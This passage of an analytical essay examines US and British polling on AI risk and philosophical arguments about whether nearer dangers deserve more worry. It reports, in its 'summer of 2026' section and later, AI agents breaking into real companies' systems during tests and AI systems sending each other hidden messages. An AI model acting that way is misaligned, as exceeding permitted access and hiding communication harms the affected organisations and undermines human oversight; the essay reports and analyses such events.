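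A separate YouGov series has better timing. Every six months since January 2021, YouGov has asked working Americans how worried they are that their type of work "could be automated within your lifetime". One wave came four months before ChatGPT's release, and the next came six weeks after it. The July 2023 wave came after GPT-4 and the warnings. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) recommends the series because comparable long-running data on attitudes to AI are rare.

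Its samples are small, however. Our World in Data's *How worried are Americans about being automated out of a job?* (2026) reports 460 to 568 respondents per wave, so changes of up to about 6 points between waves may be noise, and weighting raises that margin. Even if opinion never moved, there would be roughly a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) that at least one of the ten changes between the eleven waves would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and a commentator could probably attribute it to an AI release around the same time.

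The phrase "within your lifetime" makes the series less useful for studying nearness. Suppose a 35-year-old translator used to expect AI to take over her work in 2050 and now expects it in 2028. Her expected date has moved 22 years earlier, but both dates fall within her lifetime, so she could truthfully give the same answer. A question about the next two years would be much more sensitive to changes in expected dates.

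Gallup's August 2023 survey is the clearest sign that seeing what a technology can do can make its risks feel closer. It came soon after ChatGPT showed that a machine could write reports and computer code. According to The Columbian, the share of college-educated workers who worried about technology making their jobs obsolete had more than doubled since earlier surveys, while the share among other workers held steady at a little over 20%. Gallup links the increase to AI's new ability to do knowledge-based work. General warnings about AI would have reached both groups, so they do not easily explain why only one became more worried.

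Even so, Gallup interviewed only 491 workers in that survey. If about 200 of them had degrees and around 15% of those were worried, a change of less than about 7 points could be due to chance. College-educated workers were also less worried to begin with, and they probably read more news about AI. To check whether the demonstration itself was responsible, a pollster could divide workers by how much of their job a new model can do, and ask them about the next two years just before and just after its release.

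## Polls after AI incidents and public warnings

An accident or an expert's warning might raise concern about AI more than a model release does, because it is about the harm itself. A release shows what AI can do, but people have to work out for themselves whether it could hurt them. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the 2026 poll of voters with Jain for The Argument, asked what would make the issue matter more to the public and said he worried that the answer was a crisis.

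Two periods allow a rough test. In spring 2023, researchers and executives publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. In summer 2026, AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks on their own) broke into real companies' systems, and more warnings followed.

### One question over three years

In April 2023, within weeks of the open letter that called for a pause, YouGov first asked Americans how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. The table combines that result with later ones from YouGov (2023), YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

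| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

Concern fell by 10 points in the 20 months to December 2024, about twice the change that chance could produce between two polls of ordinary size. AI companies released several much more capable models in that time, so concern should have risen if people worry more about technologies that seem nearer.

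The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction in May 2023, between the first two polls, but concern was slightly lower in November than in April. Either the statement had little effect on Americans or its effect disappeared within six months.

Fading memory would explain the fall. The letter put human extinction in the news in March 2023, and by late 2024 many people had probably stopped thinking about it, much as households drop their insurance in the years after a flood. Everyday worries about AI did not fade in the same way. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in August 2023, and 51% were a year later. We would expect this difference if memory matters, because people come across chatbots and automated customer service every week, while little in daily life reminds them of extinction.

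But people may also have remembered the warnings and decided they were exaggerated, because by December 2024 ChatGPT had been available for two years without a catastrophe. YouGov interviewed different people each time and did not ask what they remembered, so its figures fit both explanations. It also had no figures from before ChatGPT, so the 46% could have been a brief peak caused by the letter, or it could have been the normal level, in which case the low figures of late 2024 need explaining.

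Concern rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, which forgetting cannot explain. YouGov did not link the rise to any incident or warning. The rise is only just larger than chance could produce, but chance is a less likely explanation because several other answers moved in the same direction. The share of Americans expecting AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Between March and June, the share with little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information rose from 43% to 50%, and the share very concerned about deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio) rose from 58% to 63%.

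The share of employed Americans who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025. The share worried about losing their own job or hours stayed at about 35%. So Americans became more worried about extinction while the harm closest to them came to seem less likely. This fits poorly with the nearness claim, which would lead us to expect both concerns to rise together.

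In spring 2026, before the summer's incidents, 45% of people were concerned. The two-point rise since June 2025 could easily be due to chance. But the share who were not very concerned or not concerned at all fell from 47% in November 2023 to 38% in spring 2026, while the share who were not sure grew from 11% to 18%. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who were concerned rose from 48% to 54% over the same period.

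Some of that increase may come from the questions asked before the one about extinction. The November 2023 poll was a short one-day survey. In the 2026 poll, the extinction question came last among the published questions, after others about harmful weapons, conscious machines and the use of deadly force, which could have made respondents more pessimistic. But when YouGov moved a question about "profound risks" in 2023, it got the same 46%, which suggests that such effects are small.

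### The British series

In Britain, YouGov has asked people since 2016 to choose up to three causes most likely to lead to human extinction. YouGov (2023) reports that 5% chose "robots/artificial intelligence" in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% by the middle of 2023. No other cause gained support in the 15 months after February 2022, but AI remained far behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (38%) and pandemics (29%).

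Unlike the American figures, these include a baseline from before ChatGPT. AI also improved a good deal between 2016 and 2022, but most people had no chance to use it, and few Britons came to see it as a threat. YouGov mentions both the new products and the warnings of 2023, but neither its British series nor the American polls can separate their effects. The warnings were prominent enough that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, responded publicly the week before YouGov published its results, saying that he wanted people to be reassured.

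AI jumped up Britons' list of threats, but the share who thought an extinction event likely in their own lifetime was no higher than the year before, at roughly one in ten. People apparently didn't expect extinction any sooner, which counts against the nearness claim. This evidence is imperfect because the question about lifetimes covered every cause, so fear of an early end from AI could have grown while fear of other disasters eased.

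Britons also began to want precautions against AI well before they ranked it as a leading threat. In 2023, 64% said the government should have realistic contingency plans for robots and AI, up 20 points in a year and 37 points since 2016. Support had therefore risen from 27% to 44% by 2022, while AI's place among the top threats barely changed. The format of the questions may partly explain this difference, since respondents could name only three causes of extinction but could ask for any number of plans. They could also ask for a plan without giving anything up, and almost as many (62%) wanted one for meteorites.

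Even in 2023, only 17% of Britons named AI's apocalyptic potential when asked what first came to mind about it, while 52% named its everyday effects, such as those on jobs and society.

### The summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done the same.

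People can react only to incidents they have heard about, and news of these incidents spread slowly. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health data portal in June, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. In August, most participants in the Engagious focus groups still had not heard about the attack on Hugging Face.

The warnings got wide attention in September. The Express Tribune reported that its poll on the risk to humanity followed warnings from industry figures. YouGov's article *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* refers to a series of warnings that same week, and the Quinnipiac University Poll introduced its September results by mentioning warnings about "rogue AI agents". Polls from that month therefore measure the combined response to the incidents and the warnings.

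To separate the effect of the incidents from that of the warnings, we would need a poll taken after the first incidents and before the September warnings. YouGov (2026) comes close. In its July 25–27 poll, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, after the warnings, Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that AP-NORC had found 64%. On this evidence, the warnings did not persuade many more people that AI was moving too fast. But the pollsters and the wording were different, and people who already thought so in July could have become much more alarmed without changing their answer.

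Poll results on the pace of AI development depend more on how the question is asked than on anything that happened that summer. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 47% wanted American companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The combined 77% is 13 points higher than the share in AP-NORC's poll who thought development was too fast. Quinnipiac's option to stop was probably easier to choose because it included a reason for stopping and a condition for starting again. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development rather than end it.

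### Why September's polls disagree

Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March. YouGov, which interviewed people on September 18–21, reported that concerns were "rising quickly". It also reported growing worry in Britain.

Both could be right. Suppose 55 out of 100 people expected AI to do more harm than good in March, and over the summer 20 of those 55 went from calling its risks "somewhat serious" to calling them "very serious." The share answering "very serious" in a poll would rise by 20 points, but Quinnipiac's question would show no change because those 20 people were already giving the more pessimistic of its two main answers.

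The questions also cover different parts of life. A man who plans his meals with a chatbot may read about the attack on Hugging Face and fear where AI is heading. He can still truthfully say that AI does him more good than harm day to day.

Quinnipiac's figures can move a lot, as they did in the year before the incidents. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting more harm than good rose 11 points, and the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70%, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Ordinary news about AI and its growing use at work apparently worsened people's views of its everyday effects more than a summer of security breaches did. An incident seems to change opinion mainly about the kind of danger it illustrates, and few people probably connected a break-in at a software company with their own routines.

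The headline result of Quinnipiac's September poll was that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for this question, so the result doesn't show whether the incidents had increased that concern. The closest question in March asked about concern over AI in general, and 80% were concerned. The 7-point difference doesn't show that concern fell, because the two questions were about different things.

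In response to another new question, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. The availability account could explain this result, even after months of news about agents, because most people have heard of many more cases of deliberate misuse, such as scams and fake videos. Worrying more about humans is also a reasonable view of the incidents themselves, in which companies had set up the tests and failed to contain their models. Again, no earlier figure shows whether 33% was an increase.

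Poll results differ even more on questions about extinction. In October 2025, a YouGov survey for Yahoo found that most Americans thought AI was likely to destroy humanity one day, as Android Central reported. In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least one respondent in ten must have agreed with both statements. Both could be true, since AI could destroy humanity without surpassing human intelligence, but some respondents were probably agreeing with whatever seemed plausible at the time. Seven months later, only about a quarter of voters in The Argument's poll called extinction from AI likely, but this doesn't show that belief in the danger had halved.

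Changing one noun in a poll question can matter. In YouGov polling in February and March 2026, 41% of respondents were concerned about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned about the possibility that AI would. AI is a technology, so concern about the broader category ought to be at least as high. The gap is small enough to be chance, but we would expect some gap in that direction, because people associate a particular story with "AI" but not with "a technology".

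### Liberals and conservatives

The same incidents and warnings affected liberals and conservatives differently. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov. A national average would hide most of the rise among liberals. If they made up three in ten adults and nobody else changed, their 19-point rise would add less than 6 points to the overall figure, which would be barely detectable in a poll of 1,100 people.

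Much of the partisan split on extinction may be recent. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned. Republicans were more often unsure, and among people who gave an opinion the figures were 59% and 58%. By September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans told YouGov that the risks of AI were very serious. In YouGov's July poll, 68% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too fast, a gap of 12 points. In AP-NORC's September poll, the figures were 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points.

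None of these comparisons is exact. The spring poll included only 362 Democrats and 309 Republicans, so the true gap could have been anywhere from Republicans 6 points higher to Democrats 14 points higher. Liberals are also a narrower group than Democrats and could have been more worried all along. On the broader question of whether AI in daily life is more concerning than exciting, the parties' positions had started to reverse well before the incidents. In Pew's polls, concern among Democrats rose from 31% in 2021 to 51% in 2025, while concern among Republicans fell 9 points between 2023 and 2025.

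The nearness claim could still be true if the events made AI's dangers seem nearer only to liberals. That is possible, but the claim does not explain why only liberals would react this way, so something else must have determined how people interpreted the same news.

Politicians are one possible influence on public opinion about AI. People often take their opinion on an unfamiliar subject from leaders they already support, and some of those leaders took positions in September. Common Dreams quotes Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, calling for the country to "pump the brakes" on AI until it has rules to prevent grave harm. Meanwhile, a Republican president was in charge of AI policy. Someone who trusts the administration may assume it has the danger under control and hear a warning about AI as a criticism of the president.

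Independents' answers suggest that Republicans' reluctance to worry mattered at least as much as encouragement from Democrats. In YouGov's spring poll, independents were the least concerned about extinction, at 38%. In September, 45% of them called AI's risks very serious, closer to the share of Democrats than of Republicans. If Democratic politicians had caused most of the rise in concern, independents should have looked more like Republicans. However, the two questions differ, so independents may always have been more likely to call the risks serious than to worry about extinction.

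Party loyalty also has limited influence on an issue where neither party has a clear lead in public trust. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI and 21% trusted the Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of President Trump's handling of it.

The president's party might affect how much people worry about AI, even if politicians say nothing about it. In 2023, under Joe Biden, conservatives were slightly more concerned about extinction than liberals. Under Trump, liberals were more concerned. People may expect more to go wrong when the other side is in power. If so, liberals' concern should fall and conservatives' should rise when the presidency next changes parties, whatever happens in AI.

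Liberals and conservatives also get their news from different places. In June and July 2026, 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center. That 9-point difference cannot explain the 17-point gap in concern about extinction, because it would produce a gap of only 9 points even if everyone who had heard about AI were worried and nobody else were. A difference in *what* people heard could be much larger. A channel that covers AI as a race against China may present the same break-in as a reason to build better defences, or may not report it at all.

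Trust in business is a weaker explanation. Gallup found that Republicans trusted companies to use AI responsibly more than any other political group did, which could help explain why they worry less. But their trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any group. If trust kept concern low, conservatives should have become more worried as they lost it.

Liberals may also have come to dislike AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment over the next ten years, while 66% and 50% expected it to harm jobs. Someone who objects to AI on those grounds may answer "very concerned" to almost any question about its dangers, partly to show disapproval. But the gap was much smaller when Annenberg asked about AI's overall effect on the country, with 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans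 expecting harm. Since general dislike of AI was not strongly partisan by July, it probably explains only part of the later split.

Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI. Its model of people's backgrounds and beliefs explained only 8% of the variation in concern. Because overall concern combined 16 separate worries, including inequality, discrimination and the suffering of AI systems, political groups could still differ on one of them. Conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination.

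Researchers could test the influence of politicians directly by giving people the same account of the Hugging Face attack, followed by a warning randomly attributed to a Democratic senator, a Republican senator or an engineer. If conservatives became as worried as liberals after hearing the Republican, the source of the warning would matter more than the event. If they stayed calm whoever gave the warning, the explanation would have to be their existing beliefs about AI or the people who build it. In a Quinnipiac poll, three quarters of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so the engineer's employer might matter too.

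YouGov found that worry about AI also rose in Britain in September 2026, and Britons have no reason to defend or oppose an American president's record on AI. Party loyalties may explain why American conservatives did not become more worried, but the rise elsewhere must have had other causes, of which that month's warnings are the most obvious.

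## When it is reasonable to worry more about nearer risks

Britons grew more worried about AI in September 2026, but polls cannot settle whether they were right to. If nothing had changed except that the danger felt closer, a short argument suggests they were making a mistake:

1. The date of a harm does not change how bad it is.
2. People's concern about a harm should match its expected size, meaning how bad it would be multiplied by how likely it is.
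3. So people who worry more about a harm only because it is nearer are making a mistake.

On this argument, some effects of psychological distance are not errors. If the second premise is right, people should worry less about an unlikely harm because its expected size is smaller. The dispute is mainly about distance in time.

### Whether the date matters in itself

Anyone with a pure time preference rejects the first premise. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted the premise, arguing that from an impartial point of view the value of people's happiness cannot depend on when they live. The Cambridge mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey agreed. In a 1928 paper on how much a nation should save, he called it indefensible to discount later enjoyments and blamed the habit on a weak imagination.

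In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The hundred years would be an odd excuse. Few people think we should care less about others for every yard that separates us from them, and Parfit saw no better reason to do so for every year. Discounting future deaths also gives absurd results over long periods. At 5% a year, one death today counts as much as a billion deaths in 425 years.

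Some evidence supports Ramsey's diagnosis. Coleman and DeSteno cite research showing that people picture near events more vividly than distant ones, and that those who discount money for strangers most steeply also tend to discount their own future money. But Ramsey did not always follow his principle. In a talk three years before his paper, he said that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that this was so far off that its present value was almost nothing.

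The economist Kenneth Arrow defended pure time preference in 1999. If all generations count equally and investment earns a return, people alive now should give up a large share of their income for the many generations after them. Arrow thought people could not be morally required to give up so much. He held that they may give extra weight to themselves and those close to them, even though nobody's life is worth more from a neutral standpoint. More recently, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen has defended a version based on kinship, in which later generations matter less to us because they are less closely related to us.

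Parfit had anticipated this kind of argument. He agreed that parents may favour their own children, but he did not think this excused inflicting grave harm on strangers. He also thought the discount should level off once our descendants are remote enough to be strangers. In Law's experiments, the answers of Americans who weighed present lives against future ones roughly fit this pattern, giving almost as much weight to people 100,000 years away as to people 100 years away.

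People's attitudes to their own pain raise a different challenge to the first premise. Parfit describes a patient who wakes in hospital and cannot remember whether she had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people in her place would hope for the ten hours, because that pain would be over. Philosophers call this future-bias and have usually judged it more leniently than near-bias, the preference for putting pain off. *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias* disputes this difference. If the patient's hope is reasonable, when a pain occurs can matter to the person who feels it, but that would not justify caring less about *other* people's pain because it comes later.

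For most forecasts about AI, giving nearer disasters more weight makes little difference. In the 2000s, the economist William Nordhaus used a pure time preference of 1.5% a year in his climate models. At that rate, moving a disaster from 20 years away to 5 raises its weight by about a quarter. Special concern for one's own generation adds little, because most people alive today would still be alive at either date. A small change in how likely the disaster seems could easily matter more than the change in timing.

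The dispute over discounting matters much more for judging how bad extinction would be, whenever it happened. Without discounting, the loss includes everyone who might have lived over thousands or millions of years. At a discount rate of 1.5% a year, an endless future with a steady population counts for no more than 67 years would without discounting.

### Reasons to deal with near risks first

The second premise is about how much to worry, but people also have to decide what to work on. A homeowner with a leaking roof and foundations that will fail in 20 years should fix the roof first, even if the foundations will cost more, because she loses nothing by leaving the foundations for a while. Her priorities should depend on how much good she can do now that she could not do later.

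The economist Robin Hanson, in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), gives a similar reason for leaving most work on AI risk until later. People mostly deal with a new technology's problems as they appear, and in the past they have usually needed to know in detail how a system works before they could control it. A fund for safety research, invested at 5% a year, would also be more than two and a half times as large after 20 years, and the researchers would by then know which machines to study.

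In *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Hanson imagines asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have done nothing useful. He concedes that a few people should always be working on a future problem, if only to judge whether it is time for more to join them. But he worries that if many people raise the alarm too early, the public will learn to ignore such warnings before the danger becomes acute.

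Forecasts of distant events are also less certain, but this is not clearly a further reason to wait, because an event could happen earlier than forecast as well as later. Someone who doubts a forecast of disaster in 2060 should allow for the possibility that it happens in 2035 as well as the possibility that it never happens.

Hanson's case depends on progress being gradual. He accepts that early work would make sense if dangerous AI might arrive all at once, because nobody would know when to start. Even if the average wait were two centuries, a sudden arrival equally likely in any year would have a 1 in 200 chance of coming next year, which he calls "pretty high". But he doesn't expect AI to advance in such large jumps. A reply to *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* on the forum LessWrong objects that some people who expect gradual progress, such as the researcher Paul Christiano, still worry about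 AI systems seizing control. People could still fail to use the time that gradual progress gives them to react.

Hanson's estimate of the time available has held up poorly, but his rule for when to start preparing has held up better. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and in 2022 he wrote that no current system seemed "remotely inclined to mount a coup". Four years later, AI agents were breaking into companies' computers during tests. He told AI Impacts that people should build up a field of research when the time needed to build it roughly matches the time left before they need it. Many forecasts of powerful AI are now measured in years, which under this rule is a reason to start immediately.

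### When waiting for a risk to feel near is too late

If protection takes 10 years to build and the harm is 8 years away, people needed to start two years ago. This is the lead-time argument, and it gives a simple formula:

latest safe start = date of the harm − time needed to build protection

If someone starts only when the harm feels near, perhaps three years before it arrives, less than a third of the work will be done in time. Some kinds of unfinished protection, such as a half-built dam, may be useless.

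The nearest harm isn't always the one to deal with first. A town might face a flood in 3 years that a one-year project could prevent, and the collapse in 12 years of a bridge that would take 11 years to replace. It can wait two years to start the flood project but must start replacing the bridge within one. If the residents dealt first with the danger that felt nearer, they could lose the bridge.

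Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so people have to compare the time needed to build protections with a range of possible dates. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. It is reasonable to want protections in place by these dates, though they are not predictions of a disaster. A ten-year project that began now would finish around the end of 2036, when by his estimates AGI would more likely than not have arrived. For a 75% chance of finishing before AGI, the project would have had to start in about 2017.

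The argument assumes that early work is useful, but people in the year 1000 could not have shortened the time needed to control nuclear weapons by starting early. The time needed to control AI is also uncertain and may be long. One reader of the essay discussed below doubted that anyone would work out how to give AI the right goals within 50 years. He would have made a serious start on the problem even if superhuman AI were certain to be a century away.

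### Smoke without a fire alarm

Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people who wait for a clear sign that AI is close may never get one. He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

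Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person acts calm and takes the others' calm as reassurance. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false. But everyone hears it and knows everyone else has too, so they can leave without embarrassment. He argues that no event short of AGI itself will do the same for AI, because people can always dispute what a new system means.

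Even the people closest to a breakthrough may not expect it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argues that people who say "fifty years" often mean only that they don't yet know how to do the thing, and that this feels much the same two years before a breakthrough as fifty years before.

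A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's essay illustrated this with a 20-sided die. Someone rolling until a 1 comes up should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the last one. Her estimate is correct, but the end never seems to get closer. If AI breakthroughs arrive this way, people waiting for the danger to feel near will still be waiting when it happens.

Yudkowsky also thinks people often mistake embarrassment for doubt. As a test, he suggests imagining that everyone agreed AGI had an even chance of arriving within some number of years, and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel easy, worry about what others think is holding the person back, because the estimate hasn't changed.

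In a 2021 reply for AI Impacts, Katja Grace accepts that people hide their fear and so take too few precautions, but doubts that alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by actors stayed in her seat even though a fire alarm was ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently been reluctant to leave before finishing their meals or paying.

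Grace argues that people usually escape danger through a gradual build-up of concern. One person asks whether the others can smell something, another gets up to look, and each step makes the next less awkward. She gives several examples of groups that became cautious without an undeniable sign. Biologists debated the dangers of recombinant DNA (spliced genetic material) after a few of them raised concerns. Governments began to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer after an American scientific report in 1976, nine years before researchers announced the hole over Antarctica.

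Concern about AI has so far grown more in the gradual way Grace describes. A few researchers worried early, many more signed public statements in 2023, and by 2026 most Americans thought development was moving too fast, though no single event had settled the matter. But concern that grows gradually may still grow too slowly. Grace thinks fear of embarrassment slows it, and a five-year delay matters a great deal if protection takes ten years to build.

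She also points out that people can build alarms. Students leave a dormitory when the bell rings largely because the university has told them to, under a rule written calmly, long before any fire. AI companies or governments could likewise decide in advance what they will do when a model passes a particular test, so that they don't have to wait until everyone feels the danger is near.

### Hanson on near and far thinking

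The argument that nearness misleads people implies that they worry too little about distant dangers. Hanson uses construal-level theory to suggest that they may also worry too much. In a 2008 essay reprinted in *Our Thinking*, he argues that people who think about the distant future become overconfident, rely on simple theories, and focus on unlikely global events while neglecting what is feasible. He says they also readily imagine a united, alien enemy opposed to everything they value. On this view, people who fear a war between humanity and its machines should consider whether they have been carried away. He adds that such a threat could still be real even if people are prone to imagine it.

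In *Near-Far Summary*, Hanson considers far thinking more deluded and hypocritical than near thinking, but he does not think people would do better to think only about what is near. He calls far thinking essential to human power because it gives people perspective and self-control.

Hanson's evidence came from early research on construal-level theory, including a finding that students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory if the experiment was further in the future. Since then, the multilab study has found that distance barely changes how abstractly people think, and the audit could not replicate most of the studies it sampled. Hanson's description may still fit some futurists, but construal-level theory no longer gives much reason to think it fits people in general.

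Hanson and Yudkowsky noticed the same weakness in expert forecasts and drew opposite conclusions from it. At a conference where a panel of AI researchers had been agreeing that AGI was far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, the panel gave two tentative answers. One was that AI, which then scored 50% to 60% on a test of understanding pronouns, would not reach 80%. A paper submitted within about six weeks of the conference reported scores of up to 70%. Yudkowsky concluded that the panel had no real basis for saying AGI was far away. Hanson thought that researchers who spoke of AI in general forgot the obstacles they met in their own work, so he thought their forecasts were too early. Events since then have fit Yudkowsky's view better.

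### What a demonstration should change

An impressive new model can be a good reason to worry more, because it may be evidence of how soon dangerous AI will arrive. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance of dangerous AI within 10 years. She also thinks that a certain demonstration, such as a model that runs a research project alone, has a 60% chance of happening this year if dangerous AI is that close and a 20% chance if it is not. If she sees it, Bayes' rule gives her new estimate:

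0.2 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 43%

If the year passes without the demonstration, her estimate should fall:

0.2 × 0.4 ÷ (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.08 ÷ 0.72 ≈ 11%

Before the year begins, she should give the demonstration a 28% chance of happening. The average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely each is, equals her present one:

0.28 × 43% + 0.72 × 11% ≈ 20%

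Her estimate more than doubles in the first case because the demonstration was three times as likely if danger was close as if it was not. A demonstration that was equally likely either way should not change her estimate. Hanson told AI Impacts that people had pointed to amazing demonstrations in every earlier boom in AI, going back to the 1930s, and that human-level AI had followed none of them. If this history leads the woman to raise the chance of seeing a demonstration when danger is not close from 20% to 50%, then seeing one raises her estimate that danger is close from 20% to only 23%.

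Another reason for caution, according to Yudkowsky, is that the first impressive tasks machines master tend to be easier than everyone thought. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mostly that chess did not require general intelligence. However, *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that superintelligence is most likely to arrive in a decade when both progress surprises almost everyone and a fair number of experts think that more of the same could lead to it. Surprising progress combined with such expert opinion is stronger evidence that superintelligence is near than an impressive demonstration alone.

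Later demonstrations may deserve a weaker response than the first. Once the woman's estimate is 43%, she may expect more impressive models whether or not danger is close. If she thinks the next one has a 90% chance of appearing if danger is close and an 80% chance if it isn't, seeing it raises her estimate only to 46%. Concern in Pew's polls jumped in 2023 and then stayed flat, which might have been reasonable if people already expected the models that followed.

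*Warning Shots* offers the less flattering explanation that large advances now come so often that casual observers cannot tell them apart. It compares them to spectators at a racetrack, who can hardly distinguish a car going 150 miles an hour from one going 400. People who don't notice an advance cannot respond to it properly, so unchanged poll results don't prove good judgment either.

### Expecting to be more worried later

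A common pattern of thought conflicts with the averaging in the example. Someone may put the danger at 20% today while being 90% sure that the next release will raise her estimate to 30%. Even if her estimate would otherwise fall to zero, the average of her future estimates is 27%, so she should put the danger at 27% or higher now. If she confidently expects to be more worried after the next release, and thinks that worry will be justified, she has reason to be more worried now.

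In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, described making this mistake himself. He had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. These figures implied that once such systems existed, he would be about 92% sure that humanity would survive them. When he imagined facing machines that could outdo people at science and strategy, he realised he would be far more frightened than those odds implied, and decided 5% had been too low.

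By the same reasoning, he argues that the chance of an estimate doubling should never be more than one half, and the chance of it rising tenfold should never be more than one in ten. A sceptic who puts the danger at one in a thousand should therefore be at least 90% sure that her estimate will never reach one in a hundred. Anyone who says that only a paper in a leading journal would convince them should ask how likely such a paper is.

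A person can still reasonably expect to become somewhat more worried as a risk gets nearer. Carlsmith borrows an example from Grace about a passenger in a boat on a river, with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill her, so her chance of dying is 8%. A mile downstream, she will see a sign if there is no waterfall. She should expect to see no sign and raise her estimate to 10%, but there is a 20% chance that she will see one and lower it to zero, so the average remains 8%. If her estimate jumped to 50% because she saw no sign, she would be reacting to something other than the evidence she had expected. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe is in a similar position, and should expect to worry a little more as it approaches.

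### Telling evidence from alarm

When worry rises after a demonstration, people may have learned something or may just have a vivid example in mind. If they have learned something, they should also expect the danger sooner or think it more likely. If their worry rises but neither of these expectations changes, the vivid example is probably the cause.

Worry that fades when nothing new has happened is another sign of availability, as with the households that let their flood insurance lapse. But a quiet period can also be weak evidence of safety. If the woman spread her original 20% evenly over the 10 years, then after two years without dangerous AI she should put the chance of it arriving by the original deadline at about 17%. Concern about extinction had fallen by late 2024, and some of that fall could have been reasonable for this reason.

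People who reason well also let evidence reassure them. The woman in the example must be willing to drop to 11% if the demonstration never comes. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone worried about AI say that he would accept empirical arguments for worrying more but only theoretical ones for worrying less, which meant that no empirical evidence could lower his estimate.

Evidence usually affects particular beliefs, while alarm tends to make everything look worse. *My p(doom) is 17.42%*, whose title refers to an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, revisits its earlier premises after a year in which AI systems hacked into databases and sent each other hidden messages. The author became less hopeful that more intelligent systems would behave morally, but more hopeful that people could spot a dangerous system and stop it in time.

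A pollster could look for this difference directly by describing a demonstration before it happens and asking people how likely they would think a catastrophe was after watching it. If they predicted 43% but said 70% afterward, the extra 27 points would come from seeing something they had already taken into account. Such an increase is sometimes an error. A nervous flyer knows that her fear on the plane will exaggerate the danger, so she should trust the estimate she made at home. But Carlsmith thinks AI may be more like war, in which a recruit can know the casualty figures and not grasp what they mean until he reaches the front.
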